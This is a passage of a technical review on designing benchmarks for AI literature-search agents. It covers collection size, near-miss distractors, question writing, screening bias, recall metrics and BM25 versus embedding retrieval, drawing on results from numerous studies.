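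On the scientific papers, even Opus 5.5 stopped reading everything. For BioDEX it filtered the papers by keyword, sent excerpts to its sub-agents and kept the papers they rated above a cutoff. In one run that Zhang and colleagues examined, 196 of the 232 papers it missed had passed the keyword filter but were then rated too low. It probably relied on excerpts because the papers are long. An entry in the contradiction task averages about 53 tokens, a BioDEX paper about 3,600 and an Evidence Inference document about 6,400. The contradiction task has 35 times as many documents as Evidence Inference but less than a third as much text. All the agents had very high recall on the two collections with under a million tokens, which roughly fit into a model's context. A builder should therefore report the size of a collection in tokens as well as in documents.

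### What happened when researchers enlarged BrowseComp-Plus

Four groups of researchers have added ordinary web pages to the 100,000 documents of *BrowseComp-Plus* while keeping 100 of its questions and their supporting evidence the same. These experiments come close to isolating the effect of collection size on a searching agent, although the documents are not scientific papers and the models are small and date from early 2026.

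*DR-DCI* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the largest collection, with up to 10 million documents. *Towards Retrieving Interaction Spaces for Agentic Search* (Zhuang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) and *A New Role for Relevance* (2026) each used up to 1 million, and *From Delivery to Stateful Exploration* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used up to 800,000.

The systems they tested search in different ways. Some agents receive only short extracts from the five documents that BM25 ranks highest. Others work in a shell, using commands such as grep to scan files for a word or pattern. As a compromise, a retriever can copy several hundred or several thousand candidates into a folder, and the agent gets a shell that reaches only that folder. IndexAct, the system that Kim, Kim and colleagues built, has no shell. Its agent narrows down sets of documents through an index that reports how many match a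 condition, and it requests text only when it needs to read it.

| Study | Search method | Model | Enlarged to | Correct out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | BM25 extracts only | GPT-5.4 nano | 10 million | 38 → 53 |
| Lu and colleagues | Retrieved folder | GPT-5.4 nano | 10 million | 80 → 70 |
| Lu and colleagues | Shell over everything | GPT-5.4 nano | 800,000 | 67 → 29 |
| Zhuang and colleagues | BM25 extracts, with the option of opening a document | GPT-5.4 nano | 1 million | 65 → 61 |
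| Zhuang and colleagues | Shell over everything | GPT-5.4 nano | 1 million | 71 → 60 |
| Zhuang and colleagues | Retrieved folder (RISE-BM25) | GPT-5.4 nano | 1 million | 64 → 65 |
| Zhuang and colleagues | Retrieved folder (RISE-BM25) | GPT-5.4 mini | 1 million | 77 → 81 |
| *A New Role for Relevance* | Retrieved folder (RISE-BM25) | GPT-5.4 mini | 1 million | 77 → 69 |
| *A New Role for Relevance* | Shell, most relevant documents first | GPT-5.4 mini | 1 million | 84 → 79 |
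| Kim and colleagues | Index (IndexAct) | GPT-5.4 nano | 800,000 | 70 to 74 at every size |

With 100 questions and a score near 70%, the standard error is about 4.6 points. Using the same questions at both collection sizes makes the comparison more precise, but changes of four or five points are still weak evidence of a real difference. The results large enough to interpret are the collapse of the shell agents, the 15-point gain for BM25 extracts, the 10-point loss for the retrieved folder of Lu and colleagues, and the gap between RISE-BM25's scores of 81 in one study and 69 in the other.

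The shell agents' losses are the easiest to explain, because each broad command scans every file and so takes longer in a larger collection. Lu and colleagues cut off commands after 30 seconds, and tool errors rose from 1.6% at 100,000 documents to 55% at 800,000. Zhuang and colleagues allowed up to an hour and a half per question. With a million documents, they got 60 correct answers from the same model, twice as many as Lu and colleagues got with 800,000, though their agent still ran out of time on 33 questions. These losses therefore partly depend on the computer and the time limit, and a builder who tests shell agents should report both.

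Most of the other systems barely changed, probably because the added pages are unrelated to the questions. A *BrowseComp-Plus* question combines many clues about one obscure person, paper or event, and a random web page will rarely match several of them. *A New Role for Relevance* reports that its retriever's top 10,000 documents contained 95% to 97% of the gold documents both with and without the 900,000 extra pages.

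Irrelevant pages can't explain why the agent with BM25 extracts improved. Zhuang and colleagues, who saw smaller gains with RISE-BM25, suggest two possible reasons.

One possible explanation is that the extra pages change how rare each word is, and therefore how much weight BM25 gives it. Suppose "enzyme" occurs in 2% of the original documents and 0.1% of the added pages. In an enlarged collection of a million documents, it occurs in about 0.3%, and its weight, roughly the logarithm of one over that share, rises from 3.9 to 5.8. A word like "history" that is equally common in both keeps its weight. Specialised words then count for more, which could improve the ranking. But the retrieved folder of Lu and colleagues also used BM25 on the enlarged collections, and it lost ten points. The extract-reading agent of Zhuang and colleagues changed by −3, +2 and −4 points with three different models.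 A researcher could test this explanation by searching the enlarged collection with the original word weights.

The other possible explanation is that some of the added pages answer the questions but nobody has labelled them as relevant. This is unlikely because the gain came early. The agent with BM25 extracts went from 38 to 48 when the collection doubled to 200,000 pages, reached 53 at 800,000, and was still at 53 with 10 million. If unlabelled answers were responsible, the last step should have helped most, since it added more than nine million pages. An unlucky first run may account for part of the gain.

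How much of each document the agent can read matters more than any of this. With the same model and 100,000 documents, the BM25 agent of Zhuang and colleagues answered 65 of 100 questions and that of Lu and colleagues answered 38. The first agent could open whole documents, while the second saw only extracts. Each group drew its own sample of questions, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of 27 points.

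The disagreement about RISE-BM25 is harder to resolve. *A New Role for Relevance* attributes the fall in score to the added pages, which were long articles that happen to contain many of the agent's search words. Some evidence supports this. At a million documents, text searches by the paper's own agent hit a much smaller share of the gold documents, even though the retriever had ranked them well. But when Zhuang and colleagues enlarged the retrieved folder itself from about 1,000 files to more than 40,000, accuracy changed by at most three points. The starting score of 77 in *A New Role for Relevance* is the figure Zhuang and colleagues published, so the fall to 69 compares runs by two teams. One team would have to test RISE-BM25 with both sets of added pages to find out whether the long articles caused the fall.

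### Near misses count for more than size

The pages added in these experiments were mostly easy to reject, but many papers in a scientific collection are hard to reject because they use the same dataset and method names as the paper the agent needs and have almost the same abstract.

*FORMBENCH* (Venugopal, Olivetti and Welch, 2026) separates the two effects by using two collections of about a million passages each, taken from patents on chemical formulations such as coatings, cosmetics and drugs. Both collections have the same questions and correct passages, but the distractors in one are chosen at random from other passages, while those in the other come from the same area of chemistry as the correct passages. The score, nDCG@10, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the correct passage ranks nearer the top of the first ten results.

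BM25 scored 0.467 with random distractors and 0.375 with the same number of similar ones. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, a widely used embedding model, fell 96%, from 0.213 to 0.009. Venugopal and colleagues also varied the number of random distractors. Increasing it from about 23,000 to about 749,000 lowered the embedding model's score less, by roughly half, from 0.497 to 0.235.

These tests evaluate retrievers rather than agents, which can recover from a bad ranking by searching again. The questions also favour BM25, because a model wrote them from the correct passages and reused some of their words. Even so, they are the best evidence here that similarity can matter far more than size. Similarity also helps explain why random additions did more damage in these tests than in *BrowseComp-Plus*. A random passage from another formulation patent is still fairly close to the question, unlike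 most random web pages.

The earlier example of 50,000 documents, 20 of them relevant, shows why. Suppose now that 980 of the others are near misses, and that the agent wrongly accepts 10% of these but only 0.01% of the remaining 49,000. It then makes 98 mistakes on the near misses and about 5 on the rest, so its precision is 15%. Adding another 49,000 unrelated papers lowers its precision to 14%, while adding another 980 near misses instead lowers it to 8%.

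A builder should therefore collect near misses first. The method that Chen and colleagues used for web pages also works for papers. The builder breaks each question into simpler searches, runs them with several retrievers over the wider literature and keeps all the results. Papers that cite the gold papers or test on the same dataset are another good source.

The drawback is that a near miss may actually be relevant. In the harder of the two patent collections, the distractors include every other passage from the patent that contains the correct one. Patents often repeat the same recipe, so some passages counted as wrong may well answer the question. An expert should check at least a sample of the near misses, starting with those that several agents return.

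The collection has to be too large for an agent to read in full, or the benchmark no longer tests search. With 100 questions and 50 near misses for each, it would hold about 5,000 papers, or some 30 million tokens if they are as long as the trial articles in *MExAS*. That is far more than a model can read at once, though a program like the one Zhang and colleagues wrote could still read all of it for a few dollars. A builder could add unrelated papers to bring the total to 50,000, then run a few agents at both sizes to see whether their scores change. If they don't, there is little reason to pay for a larger collection.

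## Writing questions that need the papers

Even with a well-chosen collection, a benchmark can't test how well an agent uses the papers if the agent can answer the questions without reading them. Question writers have to know which papers each answer depends on and make sure there is no easier way to find it. Most benchmark builders start from work experts have already done, the citation links between papers, or a map of what the papers contain.

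### Starting from experts' work

A published survey is the easiest source of expert judgement. It already selects the relevant papers and often sorts them, so a benchmark builder can use its reference list as the gold papers and a comparison table as a reference answer. The benchmark will then have the same gaps as the survey. Every survey has a cut-off date and a page limit, and an agent that finds a good paper the survey missed gets no credit for it. An agent searching the live web may also find the survey itself, which contains the reference answer.

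Tang and colleagues took the table-filling tasks in *SciExplore* from comparison tables in reviews. One task asks for representative language models applied in bioinformatics in 2024, and the reference table lists 17. Two specialists are unlikely to choose the same 17, so recall partly measures agreement with one review's selection. The table also lists Nucleotide Transformer, a model trained on DNA, under RNA, so an agent that classifies it correctly has that cell marked wrong.

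Specialists wrote the other tasks. For the vague descriptions, they described a paper's main idea so loosely that many papers could match, then added details that are useless as search terms but confirm the right paper. In the question about mixed crystals, those details are the six figures and the author called Wang. For the missing references, they reworded each paragraph so that its wording no longer resembled that of the papers it cites. For the database tasks, they started from the answer and replaced each name leading to it with a description, so the agent has to work back through the records. Annotators then tried every question with a search engine, and a question stayed only if they couldn't solve it within ten minutes.

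This method produces tasks that a specialist can vouch for. But it produced only 103, and Tang and colleagues say keeping them up to date takes more expert time.

### Starting from citation links

Hu and colleagues instead used citation data and a model to produce 1,200 questions in four fields. They treat two papers as related if the papers share at least four references. For a short-answer question, they pair a target paper with a related one and collect three types of clue: metadata such as the number of references, details from figures and tables, and the works both papers cite. GPT-5-mini then writes a question whose answer is the target paper.

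The answer to one of these questions is *TaSL*, a paper on dialogue systems. According to the question, the paper appeared at the Annual Meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics between 2023 and 2025 and builds on 40 earlier works. One of its figures shows the method raising a small model's score on "Task 4" from 0.33 to 0.58. The paper shares seven references with a named paper on pruning, and the question names two of them.

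Hu and colleagues inspected the questions by hand and found that any two of the three clue types were enough to locate 93.67% of the target papers. An agent that can't use one type of clue therefore still has a fair chance of finding the paper. But this also makes it harder to know what the questions test, because if the metadata and the citations usually suffice, an agent seldom has to read the figure.

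The experiments that removed clues support this. GPT-5, searching the web, scored 72% with all the clues. Its score fell by about 4% without the figure and table details, 17% without the citation clue and 24% without the metadata. DR Tulu, also searching the web, had its largest drop (22%) without the figure and table details. The same question can therefore test different abilities in different agents, and a benchmark builder who wants to test figure reading has to remove clues until the answer depends only on the figure.

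Names in the question can also make the answer too easy to find. Another question mentions a related paper, RetinaQA, and DR Tulu searched for that paper first. Its second query contained "FuSIC-KBQA", a name that isn't in the question but matches the answer's title, which ends "Fusing Supervised Models with In-Context Learning". The agent therefore had its candidate after one search, either because that search returned the answer or because the model recalled it from training.

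The other half of the 1,200 questions are open-ended requests for background reading, which GPT-5-mini also wrote from pairs of related papers. The gold papers are the two papers in the pair, which count double, and the references they share. Choosing gold papers this way costs almost nothing, but a relevant paper that only one of the two cites counts as irrelevant.

### Starting from a graph of what papers contain

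Xiong and colleagues wanted *PaperScope* to include questions that depend on several papers. Of its 2,400 questions, 2,200 depend on at least two papers and 1,400 on five or more. Papers picked at random would rarely have anything worth comparing, so the team built a graph, a network of items joined by links, to choose related papers.

1. A language model reads each paper and extracts 13 kinds of item: title, background, subject tags, contributions, methodology, datasets, results, metrics, formulas, algorithms, figures, tables and limitations. The title stands for the paper, and links join the other items to it.
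2. A program merges items that mean nearly the same thing. It converts each item into an embedding of 4,096 numbers, looks up its nearest neighbours (typically 20), and merges items of the same kind whose similarity passes a threshold. Two papers that use the same dataset are now linked through it. The program starts with clear-cut items such as tags and datasets and leaves figures, algorithms and formulas until later.
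3. The program takes 10,000 random walks through the graph, each 100 steps long. It starts 70% of them at papers and the rest at items that many papers share. When a walk reaches a paper, it heads for one of these common items with a probability of 0.3 and otherwise follows any link at random. The program then forms groups of papers that share items and ranks them by coverage, diversity, consistency and redundancy.
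4. A writer picks known facts from a group of papers and works backwards to a question that leads to them.

Computer science graduate students wrote the reasoning questions. They first chose evidence from figures and tables, such as a point on a curve and an entry in a table. They confirmed that this evidence determined an answer before they wrote the question. For the other categories, a partly automatic process drafted the questions and experts checked them.

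Xiong and colleagues also varied the settings of the walk:

| Setting | Value | Distinct groups found | Best quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk length | 10 | 2 | 60 |
| | 100 (default) | 10,000 | 1,564 |
| | 500 | 10,000 | 26,431 |
| | 1,000 | none reported | none reported |
| Bias towards common items | 0.3 (default) | 10,000 | 1,564 |
| | 0.7 | 10,000 | 1,790 |
| | 1.0 | 800 | 1,694 |

The settings affect how many groups the program finds. Very short walks stay near their starting point, and walks that always move toward common items keep returning to the same few. But the count is capped at 10,000, so the table can't show any difference between walk lengths of 100 and 500, or between biases of 0.3 and 0.7.

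The results are much weaker evidence about the questions. The quality score measures how important the shared items are and how much of the group they cover, so it describes the graph rather than the questions. The best score at 500 steps is 17 times as high as at 100, yet Xiong and colleagues keep 100 because they consider the longer walks noisy. If they are right, a high score doesn't mean a good group of papers. In the graph of the 202-paper collection, any two items are about two steps apart on average, so a walk of 100 steps could connect almost any of them.

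They report no comparison of questions written under different settings, and they attribute the difficulty mainly to the charts and tables in the papers. Grouping papers that share a dataset might work just as well as using the walks. A better test would give writers some groups of each kind, then have experts rate the questions without knowing which kind of group each came from.

### One answer, and no easy way to it

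Working backwards guarantees that a question has an answer, but the question may have more than one. Xiong and colleagues count an answer as unique if it is the only correct one within the local collection. HalfCheetah is the right answer to their MuJoCo question only if no other paper in the collection reports a higher return, so a builder who adds papers has to check such answers again.

Tang and colleagues looked for rival answers by having Gemini 3 Pro, o3 and similar models attempt each question with search. They discarded the question if a human reviewer found that another answer also fitted. This is sensible, but it slightly favours the checking models if they also take the test, because their valid alternatives are found beforehand, while one that only a different model would give may be missed and marked wrong. *CMASS* (2026), a suite of search tasks, is stricter, requiring an auditor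 to identify the condition that each plausible rival fails. It also points out that failing to find further candidates doesn't prove that none exist.

Faulty questions get through even careful checks. *FineVerify* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a model to split questions from *BrowseComp-Plus* into separate conditions and test answers against each one. It confirmed errors in 10 of 200 questions, although students had spent hundreds of hours checking the benchmark. One question asks for an e-sports player's previous team, but the player had been on more than one. *Bathys* (2026) reports a similar case in the original *BrowseComp*, where the reference answer is the actor Rishi Kapoor but Matthew Modine also fits. If 5% of the reference answers are faulty, a perfect agent may score only about 95%, and small differences between top scores mean little.

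Shortcuts are harder to see in the finished question. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FORT-Searcher*, describe four of them in questions for training web-search agents:

- One document confirms several clues at once.
- A single clue is so specific that it identifies the answer by itself.
- A name or exact number in the question lets the agent skip a step (as "RetinaQA" did).
- The model already knows the answer.

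To block these, they choose obscure subjects, spread the clues over several sources and blur exact values, so that 1863 becomes "the second half of the nineteenth century". As they removed such safeguards one by one, a strong agent's accuracy rose from 64% to 92%, and the average number of searches in its successful runs fell from 92 to 31.

A benchmark builder can check a question for shortcuts by trying them. In *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a Korean benchmark, an agent runs several searches on each draft question and, if the answer appears in the results, rewrites the question around a detail that is harder to find. Only 100 of 268 candidates passed all the filters. For questions about figures, a builder can supply the text alone to see whether the figure is needed, as Xiong and colleagues did for a sample.

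The best way to find out whether models already know the answers is to run them without search tools. In *SciExplore*, specialists preferred obscure subjects and removed identifiers that an agent could look up, yet Gemini 3 Pro without search solved 9 of the 39 database tasks, as many as OpenAI's deep-research agent did with search. Deng and colleagues also check the log of each run to see whether the model names the answer before it appears in any retrieved document. This catches runs in which the agent searched only to confirm what it already believed.

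### Dropping the questions that models can solve

Xiong and colleagues also screened their questions for difficulty, keeping only those that Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 failed to solve with a single web search. In the 500-paper collection, this removed 112 questions (9.98%), and human reviewers then removed another 82 (7.45%). (The percentages imply totals of about 1,122 before the first step and 1,101 before the second, but removing 112 questions from 1,122 should have left about 1,010.) The systems they then tested included Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, the successor to GPT-5.

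This looks unfair to Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the effect is limited. Gemini scored 3% on the reasoning questions. If it had solved every removed question and would do so again in the full test, its score on the unscreened set would be 0.0998 × 100% + 0.9002 × 3%, or 12.7%, so the screen lowered its score by at most about 10 points. Kimi K2, which had no part in the screening, scored 12%. If it could solve 60% of the removed questions, its unscreened score would be 16.8%, and its lead over Gemini would shrink from 9 points to 4. Grok 4, at 36%, would stay far ahead of Gemini in any case. These estimates are rough because the removal rate covers all the question types in the 500-paper collection, while the scores appear to come from the smallest collection.

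Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, studied this kind of screening on coding problems and multiple-choice questions, with a panel of models voting on which to keep. A model's vote matters only when the other votes leave a question on the borderline. The question then stays if the model fails it and is dropped if the model solves it, so voting can never raise the model's score when that score is computed from the same answers used as votes. With eight-model panels, taking part lowered a model's score by 4.07 points on the coding problems and 6.48 on the multiple-choice questions. With four-model panels, the reduction was roughly 8 to 10 points. *PaperScope* used only two models.

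However, Xiong and colleagues used separate sets of answers for screening and scoring. Gemini 2.5 Pro was allowed a single web search in the screening but could search the papers themselves in the test. When Li scored models on a different prompt format from the one used in the vote, the penalty fell to about a third of its size. If a change in search access has a similar effect, Gemini lost closer to 3 points than 10. GPT-5.1 probably lost less, since Li found that models related to the voting models lost only 0.66 points when their family made up half the panel.

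Li also examined a real case, the questions from the older test MMLU that were kept in MMLU-Pro after screening by eight models and a later review. Among 35 systems that scored clearly above guessing, the ranking changed no more than it would on a random subset of questions. But when Li added descendants of the screening models, 36 pairs of systems switched order, and the system that fell behind was always descended from two Llama 2 models, whose family made up four of the eight screening models. Screening therefore seems to have little effect on comparisons between systems unrelated to the screening models, as long as they score well above guessing.

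*PaperScope*'s reasoning questions don't separate most of the systems it tested, since 15 of the 16 scored 13% or less. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) describes the same problem in language tests from which researchers had used a model to remove easy questions. On two of those tests, nearly all the systems scored between 35% and 45%, so a few questions can change a system's rank.

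However, screening removed only a tenth of the questions, which can't explain the lowest scores, such as GPT-5.1's zeros on reasoning and topic induction. GPT-4o mini, a much older and smaller model, got 6% and 25% on the same tasks. Xiong and colleagues report that several systems failed to call the search and reading tools reliably, which is a more likely cause. A zero caused by failed tool calls is weak evidence of how well a model reads papers.

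A stricter screen also raises the share of faulty questions, because no model can match a wrong reference answer. Suppose 50 of 1,000 draft questions are faulty and the screening model solves 60% of the sound ones. The screen keeps 380 sound questions and all 50 faulty ones, so the faulty share rises from 5% to nearly 12%. A screen as light as *PaperScope*'s would raise it only to about 5.6%. *RankJudge* (2026), a benchmark for LLM judges, likewise reports that the hardest items separate strong systems best but are also the most likely to have wrong labels.

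Deng and colleagues measured this by auditing 150 search questions. Of the drafts accepted without changes, 94% had a unique answer, compared with 72% of the drafts that a strong agent had failed to solve. Repairs raised the second figure to 90%. Experts should therefore reread the questions that no model solves before keeping them. Builders who want a hard test should also screen questions with models that the benchmark will not evaluate, and keep the solved questions as a separate easy set so that readers can see what the screening changed.

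### Puzzles and researchers' questions

Someone who knows that a paper has 40 references and a value of 0.58 in one of its figures doesn't need help finding it. The writer of a backward question hides a known answer, whereas a researcher often doesn't know whether an answer exists. *SearchArt* (2026) criticises benchmark questions for their "artificial obfuscation" and models some of its own training questions on real user requests. *QUEST* (2026) argues that training on single-answer questions doesn't carry over to the wider range of research tasks, many of which require reconciling several sources. Some puzzles are more natural, since scientists do try to find papers they only half remember.

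Wan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepResearch Arena*, go further and argue that questions written by experts also miss how research questions arise, which is often in discussion. They used a group of AI agents to turn the ideas in transcripts of more than 200 academic seminars into over 10,000 tasks. This starting point is closer to research, though a model still words the task. The drawback is that the tasks have no fixed reference answers. Scoring depends on the pages that the tested agent cites and on a checklist that a language model writes for each task.

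People usually defend puzzles because their answers can be checked. This is a strong argument for using them to test search and reading, because a builder who knows the answer and the evidence for it can see where a run went wrong. Checking an answer is also easier than finding one. On one set of questions, GPT-5-mini was right on 45% of first attempts, but Zhao and colleagues found that when at least one of its four attempts was right, it could pick out a correct one 80% of the time. Researchers' open questions are harder to check, because two experts may disagree about the answer and nobody has a complete list of what the agent missed.

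How much realism matters depends on what a lab wants to decide. Hu and colleagues tested six agents on puzzles and on requests for background reading, and the agents ranked in nearly the same order on both. But when DR Tulu searched their fixed collection, BM25, which matches words, beat the better of two embedding retrievers by 81% to 63% on the puzzles and trailed it by 31% to 33% on the requests. A lab that chose its search tool from the puzzles alone would have overrated BM25 for the requests its scientists are more likely to make. The same model wrote both types of question from the same citation links, so questions from working scientists might differ more.

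A benchmark builder can also collect some real requests, as *ScholarCatalyst* did by having lead authors check the question behind each project. Even 30 or 40 would show whether the agents that do best on the puzzles also do best on these requests.

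## Measuring retrieval across many papers

A benchmark needs separate questions for finding a particular paper and for finding the literature on a topic, because an agent that is good at the first may be poor at the second. Someone looking for a half-remembered paper can stop once they find it, but someone starting a literature review has to keep searching and usually can't tell how much is still missing.

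### One paper or a whole literature

*SAGE* has 600 single-paper puzzles and 600 requests for background reading, each request with about 13 gold papers. It scores the requests by weighted recall, which gives some papers more credit than others. Hu and colleagues ran six agents from 2025 on both sets, with live web search.

| Agent | One paper (exact match) | A literature (weighted recall) | References per answer, one paper | References per answer, a literature |
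|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71.7% | 26.3% | 6.5 | 29.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 62.3% | 20.4% | 4.7 | 30.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 45.9% | 20.6% | 7.1 | 30.3 |
| DR Tulu | 42.0% | 17.4% | 37.3 | 36.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.5% | 11.0% | 1.4 | 14.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.0% | 16.0% | 3.8 | 22.1 |

(DR Tulu's scores in the four fields average 47.0% on the puzzles, so the published 42.0% may be a mistake.)

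GPT-5 found the right paper in 72% of the puzzles but only about a quarter of the gold papers, by weight, for the requests. Much of the gap probably arises because a puzzle describes its target in detail, while a request for background reading gives little information about most of its gold papers.

The order of the fields also differs between the two tasks. GPT-5 did best on puzzles in the humanities (79%), followed by healthcare, natural science and computer science (57%). On the requests the order was reversed, from 35% in computer science down to 19% in the humanities. All six agents did worst on the computer science puzzles, and four did best on the computer science requests. One possible reason is that computer science papers are mostly free to read on the web. When DR Tulu searched a fixed collection instead, computer science came last on both tasks.

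Exact match is more lenient than its name suggests, because it counts a puzzle as solved if the target's title appears anywhere in the answer or its citations. DR Tulu cited 37 papers per puzzle, so a user who wanted one paper would still have to pick it out of the 37. A benchmark builder can fix this by asking the agent to name a single paper and scoring only that.

Weighted recall gives each gold paper a relevance score r, which in *SAGE* is 2 for the pair of papers behind the question and 1 for their shared references:

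weighted recall = (sum of r over the gold papers found) / (sum of r over all the gold papers)

Suppose a question has the usual pair and ten shared references, worth 2 × 2 + 10 = 14 points in all. Three quite different answers then get the same score:

| Gold papers found | Weighted recall | Plain recall |
|---|---|---|
| Both main papers and one reference | 5/14 = 36% | 3/12 = 25% |
| One main paper and three references | 5/14 = 36% | 4/12 = 33% |
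| Five references | 5/14 = 36% | 5/12 = 42% |

Weighting makes sense if some papers matter more, but a benchmark builder should publish the unweighted figure too. Neither figure falls when an agent cites irrelevant papers. GPT-5's 26.3% is about 4 of the 15 points in an average question, so at most about 4 of the 29 papers it cited were gold papers.

### A survey's reference list as the standard

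Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *TaxoBench*, set a larger task. They collected 72 highly cited surveys about large language models, along with 3,815 papers that the surveys cite and classify, an average of 53 per survey. The agent receives only the survey's topic and has to find the papers. (It also has to organise them, which is a separate test.)

The best of seven commercial agents, OpenAI's o3, found 20.92% of the papers. Gemini found 15%, Grok found 13%, and the other four each found less than 7%. Zhang and colleagues later tested three newer agents. The table compares them with o3, and its counts of gold papers found are recall multiplied by 53.

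| Agent | Papers listed per survey | Gold papers found per survey | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (original test) | 35 | 11 | 20.9% | 29.3% | 24.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 66 | 11 | 20.9% | 18.7% | 19.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94 | 13 | 23.8% | 13.7% | 17.4% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 171 | 13 | 25.1% | 8.0% | 12.1% |

Qwen3.8-Max has the highest recall, but per survey it listed 136 more papers than o3 and found only about two more gold papers. At two minutes per abstract, a researcher would need four and a half hours to check the extra papers. That might be acceptable for a systematic review, but not for a paragraph on related work. It would be better to ask every agent for a ranked list and report recall after, say, 25, 50 and 100 papers. Each user could then choose a list length, and no agent could move up the ranking just by listing more papers.

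The table may understate the progress since o3. Over three runs, o3's recall averaged 17.8%, with a standard deviation of 3.0 points, so the published 20.9% came from a fairly good run. The conditions also differed, since the newer agents ran through APIs, received a neutral topic description instead of the survey's title, and were told not to copy existing surveys.

Whether these scores are low depends on how well a survey works as a standard. These surveys average 355 citations each, but even a good survey misses some relevant papers and has a cut-off date. *TaxoBench* handles the cut-off date well when measuring recall, because all its gold papers are older than the survey. Precision is less fair, because an agent loses points for listing an excellent newer paper.

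The harder problem is that another expert might have chosen different papers. Zhang and colleagues measured how far people agree when organising the same papers, but not when choosing them. If two experts working separately had only half their papers in common, an agent with 50% recall would do as well as an expert. Even by that standard, 21% recall is poor, and an agent that misses four-fifths of the papers in well-known surveys is probably missing some important ones. The fully labelled collections in *MExAS* avoid this problem of selection.

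A benchmark builder can check the gold standard with little work by asking an expert to judge a sample of the papers counted as wrong. For an average survey, o3 listed about 11 gold papers and 24 others. Suppose the expert considers 10 of the 24 relevant. Precision then rises from about 30% to 60%, and recall rises from 21% to 33%, because o3 has now found 21 of 63 relevant papers. The expert should judge papers from every agent without knowing which agent listed them. Otherwise the enlarged set will favour whichever agent supplied the extra papers.

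Copying from the source surveys can't explain o3's lead. It retrieved a source survey only 4 times, while Qwen, which had 4% recall, accounts for 77 of the 119 cases. (Qwen had only 72 runs, so the count must include repeats, and the share of runs affected is somewhat below 24%.)

### Changing the agent or the search tool, one at a time

An agent may have low recall because it searches badly or because its search tool is poor. To tell these causes apart, Chen and colleagues ran each model on *BrowseComp-Plus* with both BM25 and an embedding retriever, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, and gave nearly all the models the same prompt.

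| Model | Accuracy with BM25 | Accuracy with embedding search | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 20.8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% | 20.6 |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% | 14.2 |
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% | 14.2 |

The retriever varies across each row, and the model varies down each column. The gap between GPT-5 with BM25 and GPT-4.1 with embedding search is 20 points. When both models use the same retriever, the gap is 41 points with BM25 and 35 with embedding search.

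With embedding search, GPT-5 also retrieved 79% of the evidence documents, up from 62%, while making slightly fewer searches. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 all the evidence documents at the start, its accuracy rose to 93.5%, so its low scores were almost entirely due to poor search.

Testing a retriever without an agent can give misleading results. With the full benchmark question as the query, BM25 returned 1.2% of the evidence documents in its top five results, while embedding search returned 14.5%. When GPT-5 wrote the queries, the figures rose to 62% and 79%, a much smaller relative difference, because GPT-5 split each question into short searches that suit BM25 much better. A lab choosing a search tool should therefore test it with the queries its agent writes.

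### Why BM25 lost one comparison and won the other

*SAGE* reports the opposite result. Hu and colleagues tested DR Tulu with each of three retrievers. Two of them, ReasonIR and gte-Qwen, use embeddings, and ReasonIR was trained specifically for queries that need reasoning.

| Retriever | One paper, 5 results per search | One paper, 10 results | A literature, 5 results | A literature, 10 results |
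|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 75.8% | 81.2% | 25.5% | 30.7% |
| gte-Qwen | 46.9% | 63.0% | 26.0% | 33.0% |
| ReasonIR | 38.7% | 49.3% | 17.3% | 26.2% |

BM25 won the puzzles easily and roughly tied with gte-Qwen on the requests. Different agents or different retrievers might explain the disagreement with *BrowseComp-Plus*, but one agent, SearchR1-32B, ran on both benchmarks with two of the same retrievers:

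| SearchR1-32B with | *BrowseComp-Plus* | *SAGE* puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 3.9% | 35.0% |
| ReasonIR | 9.4% | 12.9% |

The order reverses even here, so much of the explanation must lie in the questions, the documents or the settings.

The settings turn out to matter a great deal. For each word in the query, BM25 multiplies the word's rarity weight by

f / (f + k₁ × (1 − b + b × L))

where f is how often the word occurs in the document and L is the document's length divided by the average length. A higher b penalises long documents more, and a higher k₁ gives more credit for repeated words. Suppose a page of average length uses a word three times, and a page four times as long uses it eight times. With the default settings in *BrowseComp-Plus* (k₁ = 0.9, b = 0.4), the long page scores 8 / 9.98 = 0.80 and the short one 3 / 3.9 = 0.77. With k₁ = 10 and b = 1, the long page scores 8 /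 48 = 0.17 and the short one 3 / 13 = 0.23. The default settings therefore favour long pages that mention everything.

Meng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research*, tested how much this matters on *BrowseComp-Plus*, using gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model. An index is the text that a retriever searches. In the passage rows, the agent reads the passages, and in the other rows it reads the first 512 tokens of each document.

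| Retriever | Text in the index | Settings | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | Whole documents | Default | 25.9% |
| BM25 | Whole documents | k₁ = 10, b = 1 | 50.6% |
| BM25 | First 512 tokens | Default | 51.3% |
| BM25 | Passages of up to 250 words | Default | 57.2% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | First 4,096 tokens | Not applicable | 42.1% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Passages of up to 250 words | Not applicable | 41.7% |

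BM25 came last only when it ranked whole documents with settings meant for short texts. The pattern was the same with a second model, GLM-4.7-Flash. Meng and colleagues warn that they chose BM25's parameters, k₁ and b, using the benchmark's own questions, which gives the tuned version an unfair advantage. But the 512-token and passage versions used the default settings and also beat embedding search.

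Hsu, Yang and Lin (2026), in *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini*, got a similar result with stronger models. They retuned BM25 and gave the agent separate tools for searching, browsing a long list of results and reading a document. GPT-5 scored 74.6%, slightly above its earlier run with embedding search, which scores 73.0% under the same judge. GPT-5.5 scored 83.1%. Several things changed at once in these runs, but in a separate test on 100 questions, retuning alone raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 64% to 82%.

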